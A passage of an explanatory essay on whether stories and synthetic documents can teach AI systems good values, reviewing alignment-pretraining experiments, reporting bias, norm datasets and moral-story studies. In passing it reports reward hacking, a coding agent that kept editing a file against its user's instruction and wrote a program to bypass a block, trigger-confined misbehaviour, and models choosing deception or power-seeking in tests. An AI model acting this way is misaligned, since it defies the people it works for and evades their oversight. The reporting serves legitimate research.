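Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, first on about 2.15 million example conversations and then with direct preference optimization on about 270,000 comparisons. When testing each model, they told it in the prompt that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On the questions with matching documents, the model trained on ordinary text now chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with good examples throughout.

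The advantage of the good examples therefore survived substantial later training. However, the safety part of that training mainly taught models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while the test asked about deception, seeking power and avoiding control. When feedback barely covers the situations being tested, the starting point should matter most. The experiment does not show how much of the gap would have remained if people had given feedback on the same dilemmas.

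One result runs counter to the rest. After post-training, the model shown bad examples throughout chose the bad action 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. The models given bad examples only at the end still did worse than the ordinary model, choosing the bad action about 43 percent of the time.

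A model could also get a good score without the added documents. OLMo-2, an open model of similar size, chose the bad action 8 percent of the time on the same questions with the same prompt. It differed in its training text and post-training, and did better on most tests of ability, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. But the study's ordinary model was clearly a weak baseline, and good documents might add less to a stronger one.

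Feedback also removed some of the differences that text had created. Before post-training, the good documents lowered a model's scores on questions about Machiavellian and psychopathic traits, but post-training eliminated most of the differences between models on these questions. The good documents also reduced average performance on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted in December 2025, took post-trained models and trained them further on unrelated multiple-choice questions and programming. The model trained on ordinary text returned to its earlier rate of bad choices, while the one trained on text with good examples improved. If this pattern holds more widely, expectations learned from text may regain influence when later training weakens the effect of feedback.

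Every model received the same amount of feedback, so these results don't show that stories save money on human judgments, which Frazier and colleagues had hoped a prior would do. To measure a saving, researchers would need to vary the number of comparisons and see how few a model needs after reading good documents.

### Did the stories do the work?

The added documents included science fiction passages and film summaries, but also research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters, so the main result does not separate the effect of stories from that of plain descriptions. Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, using two collections from a project called Hyperstition.

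Aaron Silverbook, who runs the project, had published 5,000 machine-written novels that retell public-domain plots. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion who does not turn evil. Existing plots were useful because language models were bad at ending stories at the right point. Silverbook's team took some plots from model-written summaries of popular books and others from an online collection, then added three random storytelling conventions to each.

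The second collection contained stories about angel-like beings who help people and follow principles from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The stories refer to these beings by a symbol that appears nowhere else in the training text, so a model could take on the role of one without inheriting the reputation of AI in fiction. Silverbook did not really expect this to work but thought it would take few enough resources to be worth trying.

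Tice and colleagues added 28,872 of these stories during midtraining and then told the model that it was one of the beings. It chose the bad action less often than a model trained on ordinary text, a result that Hyperstition described as mildly positive. The comparison probably overstates the stories' effect, because the researchers had also filtered discussion of AI out of the story-trained model's text. In the main experiment, filtering alone had reduced bad choices from 45 to 31 percent.

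Both collections of fiction did much worse than the documents written around the test questions, possibly because most of a novel is scenery, plot and other characters. In the discussion of the December version, one of the researchers estimated that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the beings should behave. The other documents may also have done well because they resembled the test, a possibility that a commenter raised in the same discussion and the paper acknowledges.

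If the density explanation is right, a developer should write short, explicit accounts of what a good AI does and why, which are closer to an annotated norm dataset than to a novel. Stories about the right dilemmas might work just as well if the explanation is resemblance. The held-out questions do not settle this, because they still concern AI safety and have the same format. A fairer test would compare articles and stories of equal length about the same situations.

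### Results in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used some of the same documents on a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers gave one copy of the model 230,000 good documents, a second copy 230,000 bad ones, and a third copy neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through supervised training and reinforcement learning.

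On the original multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on the good documents did best and the copy trained on the bad ones did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and all three copies did much better overall. The gap narrowed on the textbook questions.

It mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. Training on good documents led to better behaviour in a test that tempted the model to blackmail someone, but training on bad documents led to better results in a test of concern for human well-being. When the copies worked as agents on tasks that offered chances to cheat or break rules, their average scores did not differ significantly.

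OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the topic of misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which would help it learn good conduct later. This would also fit the finding that, in the smaller models, bad examples led to surprisingly good results after post-training.

The experiment is strong evidence that these particular documents won't transform a capable model's behaviour. It tests the combination of stories and feedback less directly, because OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. After the documents, OpenAI trained mainly on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few.

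Geodesic Research, where Tice works, has also changed its approach since the original study. In 2026 it wrote that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when production post-training follows it. It now suspects that long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks is a leading cause of misbehaviour, and it is looking for documents that would help keep a model from learning bad habits during that training. It has also moved from full pretraining to midtraining so that it can work with larger models.

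In one follow-up, Edward James Young and co-workers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special mode, which a marker in the text switches on. They report that this confined the model's misbehaviour to that mode. The documents only had to affect where misbehaviour appeared, not prevent all of it.

OpenAI listed other kinds of material worth trying, including text about a model's specification, which is the developer's written account of how the model should behave. *Model Spec Midtraining*, a paper from May 2026, takes this approach. Such documents can cover the rules a developer intends to enforce, so they are more likely to agree with the later feedback. Anthropic has also added stories about well-behaved AIs to Claude's training.

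### The sceptics

Much of the published scepticism is older than these experiments. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* dates from 2025, when Claude 4 was a current model. The group had published a scenario in which AI escapes human control, and some readers objected that such writing could help cause that outcome.

The group replied that pretraining has less influence than the training that follows it. It said that Claude behaved like the assistant its developers had trained rather than like a robot from a film, and even seemed to share their interest in animal welfare, which most writing on the internet doesn't show. The group also expected reinforcement learning on difficult tasks to make up a growing share of training and to reward getting results by almost any means. It gave the example of a coding agent that kept trying to edit a file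 after its user had told it not to, at one point writing a separate program to get around a block.

Its main evidence was an experiment by Anthropic on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it properly. One copy of a model was trained on invented documents that described Claude as a frequent reward hacker, and another on documents that said Claude never did this. The first copy was more likely to reward hack, but even simple post-training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the effect.

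Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, was more worried but also cautious. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, apparently from late 2025, he called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", but thought the mechanism was probably real and would matter a great deal if research confirmed it.

*Alignment Pretraining* has since provided some of the missing research, showing that text about AI can change a small model's choices when everything else stays the same. Turner's caution still applies to how much this effect matters in the largest models. The AI Futures Project's claim about later training has held up fairly well, since the documents made little difference in OpenAI's realistic tests. But the 34 and 9 percent results show that later training does not always erase what a model learned from text.

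The AI Futures Project also said that any one piece of writing would make very little difference, and the new experiments give no reason to doubt this. Tice and colleagues added billions of tokens to get their main result, and half a billion in the late-stage version. The AI Futures Project pointed out that if the effect were real, developers could use it deliberately by giving a model a million stories about good AIs. Tice and colleagues have since generated about 7.5 million documents about good AIs.

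A newer objection is that so much invented text could itself cause trouble. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026) argues that a capable model may recognise the documents as fabricated, since nothing else in its training text refers to them. The model might conclude that its makers had tried to manipulate its view of the world, and respond by adopting the persona of someone who rebels against a deception. The post presents this as speculation, and no experiment has shown it happening.

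A commenter on the post replied that developers don't need to deceive the model, because they can tell it during training that the documents are synthetic and what they are for. The commenter also cited a 2025 study in which the apparent reliability of a document's source had little effect on how well this kind of training worked. The post's author supported telling the model but noted that the study used about 20 million tokens, while the synthetic documents for *Alignment Pretraining* contained about 11 billion. Being open with the model should be easier with fiction than with invented news reports or research papers, because a story can set an example without being presented as fact.

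## Which situations each source covers

Stories can describe events that are too rare or dangerous to stage for a rater. The 60 people who wrote about John and Sally did not need to have seen a bank robbery. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues suggest in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (2012) collecting stories from experts for situations that few people have lived through, such as submarine accidents. Experts can often tell a story about what they know even when they would struggle to state it as rules.

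A robot trained on stories would have some information about armed robberies before it encountered one. It might also greatly overestimate how common they are, and lack information about some of the most ordinary steps of an errand.

### Reporting bias

In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term reporting bias for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

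| Phrase | Count | Phrase | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 |
| his, her, my or your eye(s) | 18,455,030 | his, her, my or your spleen | 47,216 |

A program that extracts general knowledge from text can exaggerate the bias. One such program found 31,168 statements that a person may be late and only 14 that a person may be on time.

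Gordon and Van Durme compared the web text with official figures for crashes. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and planes about once every 80 million, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. It contained about 7,300 mentions for each American plane crash that year and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. These ratios are rough because the text also covers other years and countries.

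Gordon and Van Durme say the bias arises because people leave out what their audience already knows and prefer subjects that interest them, which is close to Riedl's explanation of why stories are selective. The bias also varies by genre, so crime novels and children's comics would distort a robot's understanding of the pharmacy in different ways.

A simple formula shows the effect on a learner that counts. If p(e) is how often an event e happens and q(e) is the chance that somebody writes about it, then

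share of the text about e = p(e) · q(e) / Σ p(e′) · q(e′)

Suppose 100 of 10 million pharmacy visits are robberies. If people write about half of the robberies and one in 100,000 of the other visits, there will be 50 accounts of robberies and about 100 of ordinary errands. Robberies then make up a third of the accounts but only one in 100,000 visits. Collecting more text of the same kind would not change that share. Correcting it would require knowing how likely people are to write about each kind of visit, which the text does not show.

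Language models use far more context than programs that count phrases, so they probably have less trouble with simple facts like "everybody breathes". The bias is more likely to affect their estimates of how common something is.

### A norm that nobody mentions

People describing a trip to the pharmacy do not mention that they did not rob the pharmacist. Commissioning stories about ordinary errands makes robberies less overrepresented, but these stories still leave the norm against robbery unstated.

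Harrison and Riedl's one-point penalty on everything outside the plot still discourages robbery, but it also discourages holding the door for someone. Writers omit robbery because it is rare on an ordinary errand, and they omit holding the door because it seems too trivial to include. A program that has only the stories can't tell these cases apart.

An event that a writer mentions can still be left out of the plot graph, because an order of events found in only one story never reaches the confidence threshold. If one writer in sixty described a customer collapsing at the counter, the program would drop the collapse from the graph, however much it mattered. General web text, by contrast, overrepresents rare events.

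Li and colleagues acknowledge that interesting stories usually depart from the norm and that their method would struggle to capture them. They suggest learning the graph of the ordinary situation first, then asking people for interesting variations on it. Other researchers had already asked online workers how a familiar situation could go wrong. Workers asked this about the pharmacy might well describe a robbery.

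Unstated norms also show up when someone breaks them. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for sentences in which an expectation fails, such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break," which implies that dropped glasses often break. They also recommend looking for what a sentence presupposes. For example, "I forgot the money to buy groceries" presupposes that people pay for groceries.

The same approach could work for the prescription errand. "He walked out without paying" is worth writing because customers normally pay. A crime report may therefore be better evidence of this norm than several stories about uneventful errands that don't mention payment. But the report is only evidence of what people expect, so a learner would need something more to conclude that theft is wrong.

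### Filling in the missing steps

A plot graph can supply some steps that an individual story omits. If most writers mention paying, a program can infer that the customers in the other stories paid too. Purdy and Riedl's *Reading Between the Lines* presents a system that makes such inferences by matching the sentences of a new story to events in the graph, then looking for other events that could have happened between the matched ones.

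The system treats one of these events as certain if the graph requires it before a later event in the story and no alternative could have taken its place. It rates other events by their position in the graph and discards any that the graph marks as incompatible with the story.

To test the system, Purdy and Riedl generated 2,000 stories from graphs of a restaurant visit and a simplified bank robbery, then randomly deleted events. The system had to assign the probability of each missing event to one of four bands. It chose correctly 74 percent of the time for the restaurant and 70 percent for the robbery, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

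The correct answers came from an exhaustive search of the same graphs, so the test measured how well a fast method reproduced a slow one, not whether human readers would draw the same conclusions. It also left out matching sentences to events, which had caused problems in Robbery World.

This kind of inference could go wrong in the earlier pharmacy example, where the graph required payment before the customer left. From "She took the medicine" and "She left", the system would conclude with certainty that she had paid. That is right for most customers, but the system would conclude the same about a thief if the story omitted the fact that she hadn't paid. The system also cannot infer an event that is missing from the graph, so inference would not add robbery to a graph of honest errands.

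### Asking for the norms directly

Norm datasets avoid part of this problem because their contributors state or judge norms explicitly. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 155,000 norms, each tied to a social setting and the roles of the people in it. These details matter because a pharmacist may take medicine from the shelf behind the counter, but a customer may not.

A dataset's coverage still depends on where its situations come from. *Social Chemistry 101* and *Scruples* drew many of theirs from online forums where people describe conflicts or ask whether they were in the wrong. People are more likely to post there when the answer is in doubt, so these collections probably contain few questions as easy as whether it is acceptable to rob a pharmacist. *Goofus & Gallant* has many easy cases but no bank robberies, which may help explain its classifier's poor ratings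 in Superhero World.

### What raters get to see

Feedback can cover behaviour too dull for a story. Few authors would write about a robot that blocks the pharmacy door while it waits, but a rater watching the robot would notice. However, raters' judgments provide little information about behaviour they have not seen.

Raters can easily miss rare behaviour. If a robot steals on a fraction p of its errands, the chance that raters see no theft in n errands is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a robot that steals once in 10,000 errands, that chance is 37 percent after 10,000 errands and 5 percent after about 30,000. If the robot then ran a million errands, it would steal about a hundred times.

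Long behaviour is difficult for a different reason. If a robot walks out of a pharmacy, a clip as short as those Christiano and colleagues used would not show whether it had paid. Watching two complete twenty-minute errands would take forty minutes, most of it uneventful walking.

Collecting human feedback on harmful behaviour requires letting the robot misbehave or using a substitute, such as a simulator or a written description. But a rater who reads a description is judging a short story about a robot, much like an entry in a norm dataset, so human feedback loses the advantage of being based on the robot's own behaviour.

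Designers can choose which behaviours to show raters instead of sampling at random, although they need some idea of what to look for. Feedback for language models can have similar gaps. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, for example, post-training barely covered dilemmas about deception and power. Raters who judge chat answers also see little of how a model behaves when it acts as an agent.

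### The level of detail

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) raise another objection, that stories may lack the detail to describe sophisticated behaviour such as driving. They make the point in one sentence and do not test it, but it is plausible. For example, "She overtook the lorry" leaves out her speed, the gap she left and when she checked her mirror.

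Harrison and Riedl leave the actions between story events to reinforcement learning, which works for finding a route through a simulated town. But the agent loses a point for each of these actions, so it learns to reach the next event as quickly as it can. A lot of considerate driving happens between the events a story would mention, and on a motorway the quickest way from "she joined the traffic" to "she took the exit" might involve tailgating and cutting in.

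Wu and Lin propose using detailed recordings of people going about any kind of business, on the assumption that most people behave ethically most of the time. Their method estimates how often people take each action in a given situation and adds a term to the agent's reward:

| Condition | Added reward |
|---|---|
| People almost never take the action, and the agent is more likely to take it | −c₁ · D |
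| People usually take the action, and the agent is less likely to take it | +c₂ · D |
| Anything else | 0 |

D is the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the one estimated from people, and the designer chooses c₁ and c₂. In one test, a simulated car had to avoid other cars on a road where injured cats lay in some of the lanes. The task reward did not depend on the cats. With the added term, the agent hit far fewer cats, and the number of collisions with cars did not differ significantly.

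Wu and Lin generated the "human" driving with a program that put sparing the cats ahead of avoiding collisions. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a norm from detailed recordings that contain it, but recordings of real drivers might not contain this one, because real drivers seldom meet injured cats. When there are no recordings of a situation, the formula assigns the same probability to every action a person could take. With three steering options, each gets a probability of one third, which should trigger neither the penalty nor the bonus, so the agent keeps its original reward.

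Human feedback captures fine detail better than stories do, because a rater can recognise good movement without describing it, as with the simulated robot's backflips. A passenger could also say which of two lane changes felt safer.

### Human work for each situation

The published figures allow a rough comparison of costs. The costs below come from the prices that Li and colleagues paid for stories and from the estimate by Christiano and colleagues that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36:

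| What people provided | Amount | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about a fast-food restaurant | 30 | $18 |
| Stories about a cinema date | 68 | $41 |
| Stories about a bank robbery | 60 | $36–60 |
| Comparisons for one simulated robot task | 700 | $5 |
| Comparisons for one Atari game | 5,500 | $40 |

Li and colleagues suggest that about 40 stories can be enough for one situation, which would cost $24 at 60 cents each. Comparisons were cheaper for a short movement that raters can judge at a glance.

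For longer tasks, stories cost less to collect than human comparisons. Comparing 700 pairs of twenty-minute errands would take about 470 hours and cost roughly $3,400 at the same hourly wage. Sixty stories about the errand would still cost $36 to $60, because a writer can describe a whole afternoon in fifteen sentences.

The table leaves out some of the work behind the stories, such as preparing the instructions and correcting the graphs. Li and colleagues also paid 144 workers 12 to 20 cents each to check the order of events in the cinema graph, for a total of between $17 and $29, or roughly half the cost of the stories. Wu and Lin argue that recordings of general behaviour would be cheaper than demonstrations of a particular task, but they simulated their recordings and give no price.

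The *Goofus & Gallant* classifier was reused across three text games without new labels, although each game needed its own descriptions of actions. A plot graph covers only one situation, so each new situation needs its own graph. At the price of the robbery collection, the stories for a thousand errands would cost $36,000 to $60,000, and someone would first have to come up with the errands.

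## What a story shows and what it approves

Even with stories that covered every errand, a learner could imitate the wrong acts, because writers describe acts they condemn as readily as acts they admire. Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, an article about Riedl and Harrison's work, raised this objection, citing Robin Hood, who is both a criminal and the hero, as well as antiheroes and unreliable narrators.

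Riedl told Vice that he was uncomfortable with removing such stories. He said that leaving out antiheroes might give a false picture of a society, and that more examples make it easier to find the "average behavior". Whether averaging works depends on how often stories mislead a learner and whether they all mislead it in the same direction.

### The cues readers use

People rarely mistake description for approval, because they use cues beyond the act itself. These are some examples from a pharmacy:

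| Case | Example | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Villain | Marlow shoved an old woman aside, snatched her pills and laughed. | The harm to the victim, and words such as "snatched" |
| Criminal hero or antihero | Ana had no money, so she stole the insulin her brother needed. | Her motive and lack of alternatives, which may excuse this theft but not theft in general |
| Unreliable narrator | "I only borrowed the pills. I can't think why the pharmacist screamed." | The events contradict the narrator's account |
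| Satire | A columnist proposes to end queues by serving the strongest customer first. | The proposal is absurd but the tone is earnest |
| Sarcasm | "How kind of him to push in. The rest of us only had fevers." | The praise does not fit the facts |
| Norms of a fictional world | On the moon colony, she took her pills without paying, as everyone did, and the pharmacist waved. | Nobody in the story is surprised |

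A program that processes one sentence at a time, as the *Goofus & Gallant* classifier does, can't use some of these cues. "Snatched" is in the same sentence as the theft, but the pharmacist's scream might come a page later. The cue for satire may not be in the text, since a reader has to know how queues work and perhaps which magazine printed the column.

Ana's case is difficult even with the whole story. Readers may hope she gets away and still not want thefts at their own pharmacy. If a learner can attach only one label to the theft, it loses either the readers' sympathy for Ana or the norm against stealing.

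Frazier and colleagues asked the people labeling their science fiction sentences to judge each event by the standards of its fictional universe. This kept people from marking ordinary events in space as abnormal. But the labels then describe the fictional society's norms, so a robot that learned from the moon colony would take things from a pharmacy on Earth without paying.

The literary critic Wayne Booth first defined the unreliable narrator in 1961. His definition, quoted in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025), is that a narrator is reliable if he speaks or acts in accordance with the norms of the work, meaning those of its implied author, and unreliable if he does not. On this definition, a reader needs some idea of what the author approves of before she can tell whether to trust the narrator. A machine meant to learn norms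 from stories would therefore need to know some of those norms already.

### Do protagonists act well?

A learner would avoid much of this difficulty by copying the heroes and avoiding what the villains do. Frazier and colleagues write that protagonists often show the virtues a culture idealises, while antagonists regularly break its norms. They did not measure how often this holds, but several collections of stories give a rough idea.

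The rule fails completely for the commissioned bank robbery stories, whose main character is the robber. It also fails for many of the Reddit accounts in *Scruples*, where the main character is usually the narrator. The narrator was blamed in about 30 percent of the sampled judgments, although that forum attracts doubtful cases.

*Plotto*, the 1928 book of plot ideas, may be worse, because plots depend on conflict and main characters cause a good deal of it. In one plot point that people labelled non-normative, the primary character forges a friend's name to escape his debts. Frazier and colleagues do not state which label was more common. If "positive" meant normative in their *Plotto* results, as it did for the comic, only about a quarter of the phrases were normative, though the raters were judging how surprising the behaviour was.

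A short calculation shows how much such exceptions matter. Suppose bad characters violate norms in 80 percent of their acts and good characters in 10 percent. A program sorts the characters into two equal groups, "good" and "bad", and a fraction e of each group is in the wrong place. The observed rates of violation are then

"bad" group: 0.8(1 − e) + 0.1e

"good" group: 0.1(1 − e) + 0.8e

and the gap between them is 0.7(1 − 2e).

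| Fraction mislabelled (e) | Violations in "bad" group | Violations in "good" group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 66% | 24% | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 31% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 38% | 52% | −0.14 |

The difference in behaviour between heroes and villains is still clear when one character in five is mislabelled. It disappears when half are mislabelled, and beyond that the characters labelled as heroes behave worse than those labelled as villains. Frazier and colleagues point out that somebody could deliberately swap every label and produce a model that favours bad conduct.

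Adding more stories, as Riedl suggests, helps as long as e is below one half, because it reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't widen the gap. The number of acts needed to detect a gap grows roughly with 1/gap², so a learner needs almost three times as many acts when e is 0.2 as when it is 0, and 25 times as many when e is 0.4. A researcher who knew e could also divide the observed gap by (1 − 2e) to recover the true gap.

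However, the formula assumes that the mistakes are random, and in fiction they follow genre. Heroes steal in heist films and lie in spy novels, but few heroes are cruel to animals. A rule that was wrong about 20 percent of characters overall could be wrong about most of the characters who steal. A learner would then correctly conclude that cruelty to animals is bad but wrongly conclude that theft is good, and adding more heist films would make it more confident in that error.

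Labelling acts by character causes mistakes even when every character is in the right group. In this example, a fifth of the villains' acts are harmless, such as buying bread, and the rule would mark them as bad. *Goofus & Gallant* mostly avoids this because the cartoonists show Goofus only when he is misbehaving.

### Fables with stated morals

Fables often include the author's judgment of what happens in them. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) collects 709 fables and short stories with their morals, mostly from the Western tradition and especially from Aesop. In one, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to whoever removes it. A crane puts her head in his mouth and pulls out the bone. When she asks for her reward, he says that getting her head back unharmed was reward enough. The moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

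A learner that treated a character's success as a sign of approval would copy the wolf, who is cured and pays nothing. The moral prevents this mistake because it describes the wolf as wicked. But it only advises the crane on whom to help, so the learner still has to infer the norm a pharmacy robot needs, which is that one should pay what one owes.

To test whether language models can find the moral of a fable, Marcuzzo and colleagues gave them five choices for each one. Two of the wrong answers were morals from other fables, one of them altered to mention traits of this fable's characters. A language model wrote the other two, one from the characters' traits alone and one from the first tenth of the story. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 84.8 percent of the time and GPT-4o 84.0 percent, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

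Nearly every model's most common mistake was choosing the moral based on the story's opening. One wrong answer for the wolf and the crane is "Desperation can turn foes into allies", which would fit if the story ended before the crane asked for her reward.

Changes to the test exposed further weaknesses. When Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options", no model chose that option more than about 30 percent of the time. The models had also judged each moral separately as true or false. GPT-4o had rejected as false about a fifth of the wrong morals it chose, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rejected 38 percent of its own. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may be one cause, since the models seem to avoid rejecting every option. GPT-4o's score also fell to 71.7 percent when the researchers swapped characters, added misleading traits and inserted empty remarks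 such as "It is what it is".

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better. But the original scores may be too high, because many of these fables and their morals were probably in the models' training data. New fables would be a fairer test.

### Labels from readers

Researchers can also ask readers what they think of each act, though this works best on clear cases. Frazier and colleagues discarded the items on which their raters disagreed, which were 38 percent of the *Plotto* phrases and 44 percent of the science fiction sentences, so the remaining examples were the ones people found easiest to judge.

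Trained readers can agree on harder material, but they take time. Brei and colleagues had ten people with degrees in English literature label 817 short first-person texts for signs of unreliability, with at least two readers for each text. Their agreement was between 0.71 and 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and they settled the remaining differences by discussion. The labelling took an estimated 172 hours, although no text was longer than a few pages.

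Language models could speed this up by suggesting labels, but the suggestions can influence the readers. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) cites an experiment in which seeing a model's suggestions changed how people labelled subjective material.

### Can language models recognise an author's stance?

If language models could reliably tell approval from description, they could label stories without human readers. Results on sarcasm are encouraging for clear cases. Haman had 59 models sort 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research into praise, criticism, sarcasm, questions and procedural remarks. The best inexpensive models matched the reference labels about 97 to 99 percent of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, matched them on only 4 percent of the hard sarcastic posts.

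Three leading models produced these labels, and Haman dropped from the benchmark any post on which they disagreed. Haman also cites a 2025 study in which both people and models were unreliable at detecting sarcasm. *RAM-SD* (2026), which proposes a system of several cooperating models for the task, describes language models as the leading method but notes that they are sensitive to how instructions are worded and have trouble with cultural nuance.

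Written stories also lack the sound of a speaker's voice, one of the best cues to sarcasm. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) tested sound, words and video separately on English and Chinese recordings, and found sound the most useful. On one of the two datasets, a system that combined all three had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 75 out of 100, compared with 67 for words and video without sound. A novelist can write "he said drily", but often leaves readers to imagine the tone.

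Unreliable narrators were much harder for the models that Brei and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked for three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence of unreliability | Example | Best average score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal habits | The narrator admits that it was long ago and hard to remember | 64 |
| Conflicting perspectives | Another character contradicts the narrator | 36 |
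| Stock characters | The narrator is a naïf, a madman, a clown or a pícaro, a rogue who justifies his own schemes | 31 |

The pícaro is the closest of these to an antihero, and the models did worst on the category that includes him. To recognise a rogue, a model has to work out what the narrator wants and whether his excuses are sound, while it can find a verbal habit in a single phrase. The models are older or smaller ones, so the order of difficulty is more informative than the scores. Brei and colleagues follow Booth in excluding narrators who lie on purpose, so even a perfect score would not cover them.

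Training on clear examples before ambiguous ones improved the results of some smaller models. A commenter on *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, the forum post that reprinted Riedl's remarks, had proposed teaching values in a similar order. A machine would start with stories in which good and evil are obvious, as children do, and move on to morally complicated ones once it had a secure foundation.

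The difficulty of judging fiction also affects safety checks on training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found that harmful lessons can pass a safety screen when they are inside fiction.

### Adding the judgment to the text

Another approach is to state the judgment in the training text, so the learner does not have to infer it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write first-person comments and inserted them into about 10 percent of the documents used to pretrain other models. The comments averaged 53 tokens and applied a written list of principles to the text before them. After the sentence about Marlow, for example, a comment might say that taking someone's medicine by force is wrong.

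The model still learns what robbers do, which it needs in order to understand the world, and it also learns a separate voice that judges them. Later training on conversations connects this voice to the assistant. Minder and colleagues added comments to every document that a classifier rated as harmful, and to a similar amount of harmless text so that the voice would not appear only alongside bad behaviour.

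They tested the method on models with up to 3 billion parameters. Models that received the comments throughout pretraining made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, while models that received them only at the end did not improve. The difference between early and late comments was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model with less training and 19 points for the largest. (The documents about good AIs that Tice and colleagues used, by contrast, worked very well when added late.) The comments helped less when the later conversations did not match their voice.

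These results suggest that a model can learn from a description of bad conduct without adopting the conduct. But the norms came from the list of principles, and the documents supplied only situations to apply them to. The method therefore gives up much of Riedl's original hope that stories would supply values nobody had written down. It also produces no explicit reward function. Because each comment is based only on the text before it, a comment halfway through the fable could praise the wolf's generous offer.

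### Stories that changed children's behaviour

Recognising what a story approves of does not guarantee acting on it. *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 268 Canadian children aged 3 to 7. Each child had to guess what a toy was from its sound. The experimenter then told the child not to peek at the next toy and left the room for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 children peeked. When the experimenter came back, she read the child a story and then asked whether the child had peeked.

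Some children heard "Pinocchio" or "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which lying has bad consequences. Others heard a story in which George Washington admits cutting down a cherry tree and his father praises his honesty. A control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which is not about honesty. Only the Washington story significantly reduced lying, by about 18 percent according to Lee and colleagues. Roughly half of the children who had peeked still lied after hearing it.

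In a second experiment, 60 other children heard a version in which George lies and his father takes away his axe. This version had no significant effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that praising honesty works better than warning against lies. But the new ending removed both the reward for honesty and the honest act itself, so children could no longer copy George and had to work out what he should have done.

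Two studies in China found a similar pattern. In *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested Chinese stories on children aged about 5 and 6, all of whom had peeked. Of the 36 children in each group, 13 confessed after a story in which honesty was rewarded, 5 after one in which a lie was punished, and 3 after an unrelated story.

In *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025) tested children aged 7 to 11. After the Washington story, 79.2 percent behaved honestly, compared with 42.6 percent in the control group. These figures include children who had not peeked and so had nothing to confess. "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" had no significant effect, although the paper gives a different control figure for that comparison. After a second experiment, Liang and colleagues attributed the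 benefit of the Washington story to its message that honesty has good consequences.

Other attempts to repeat the result have at least partly failed. According to Sai and colleagues, neither kind of story increased confessions among children aged 3 to 6 in Romania. *Can classic moral stories with anthropomorphized animal characters promote children's honesty?* (National University of Singapore, 2025) found an effect in Singapore at ages 3 and 4 but not at 5 and 6. Stories about elephants and rats also worked less well than stories about people.

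The children may also have needed an adult to tell them to follow the story's example. Lee and colleagues told the children in their study to be like George Washington before asking about the toy. In *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty*, a study of 383 children aged 3 to 6, Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that stories increased honesty only when the experimenter encouraged the children to be like the protagonist. This suggests that an adult has to say which character to copy. But Sai and colleagues describe no such encouragement in their first study, and their story still increased honesty.

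These studies tested children, not language models, and measured honesty only a few minutes after a story. Still, they give a reason to doubt that clearly condemning bad conduct is enough. Tice and colleagues found something comparable in language models, where good examples helped more than filtering.

### When raters do not mean what they choose

Human feedback narrows the gap between showing and approving, because a rater is asked directly which behaviour is better. But her answer may not reflect what she wants. She might choose the robot that steals the medicine because the video is funny, or press the wrong button. She might also prefer a robot's confident explanation to a correct one.

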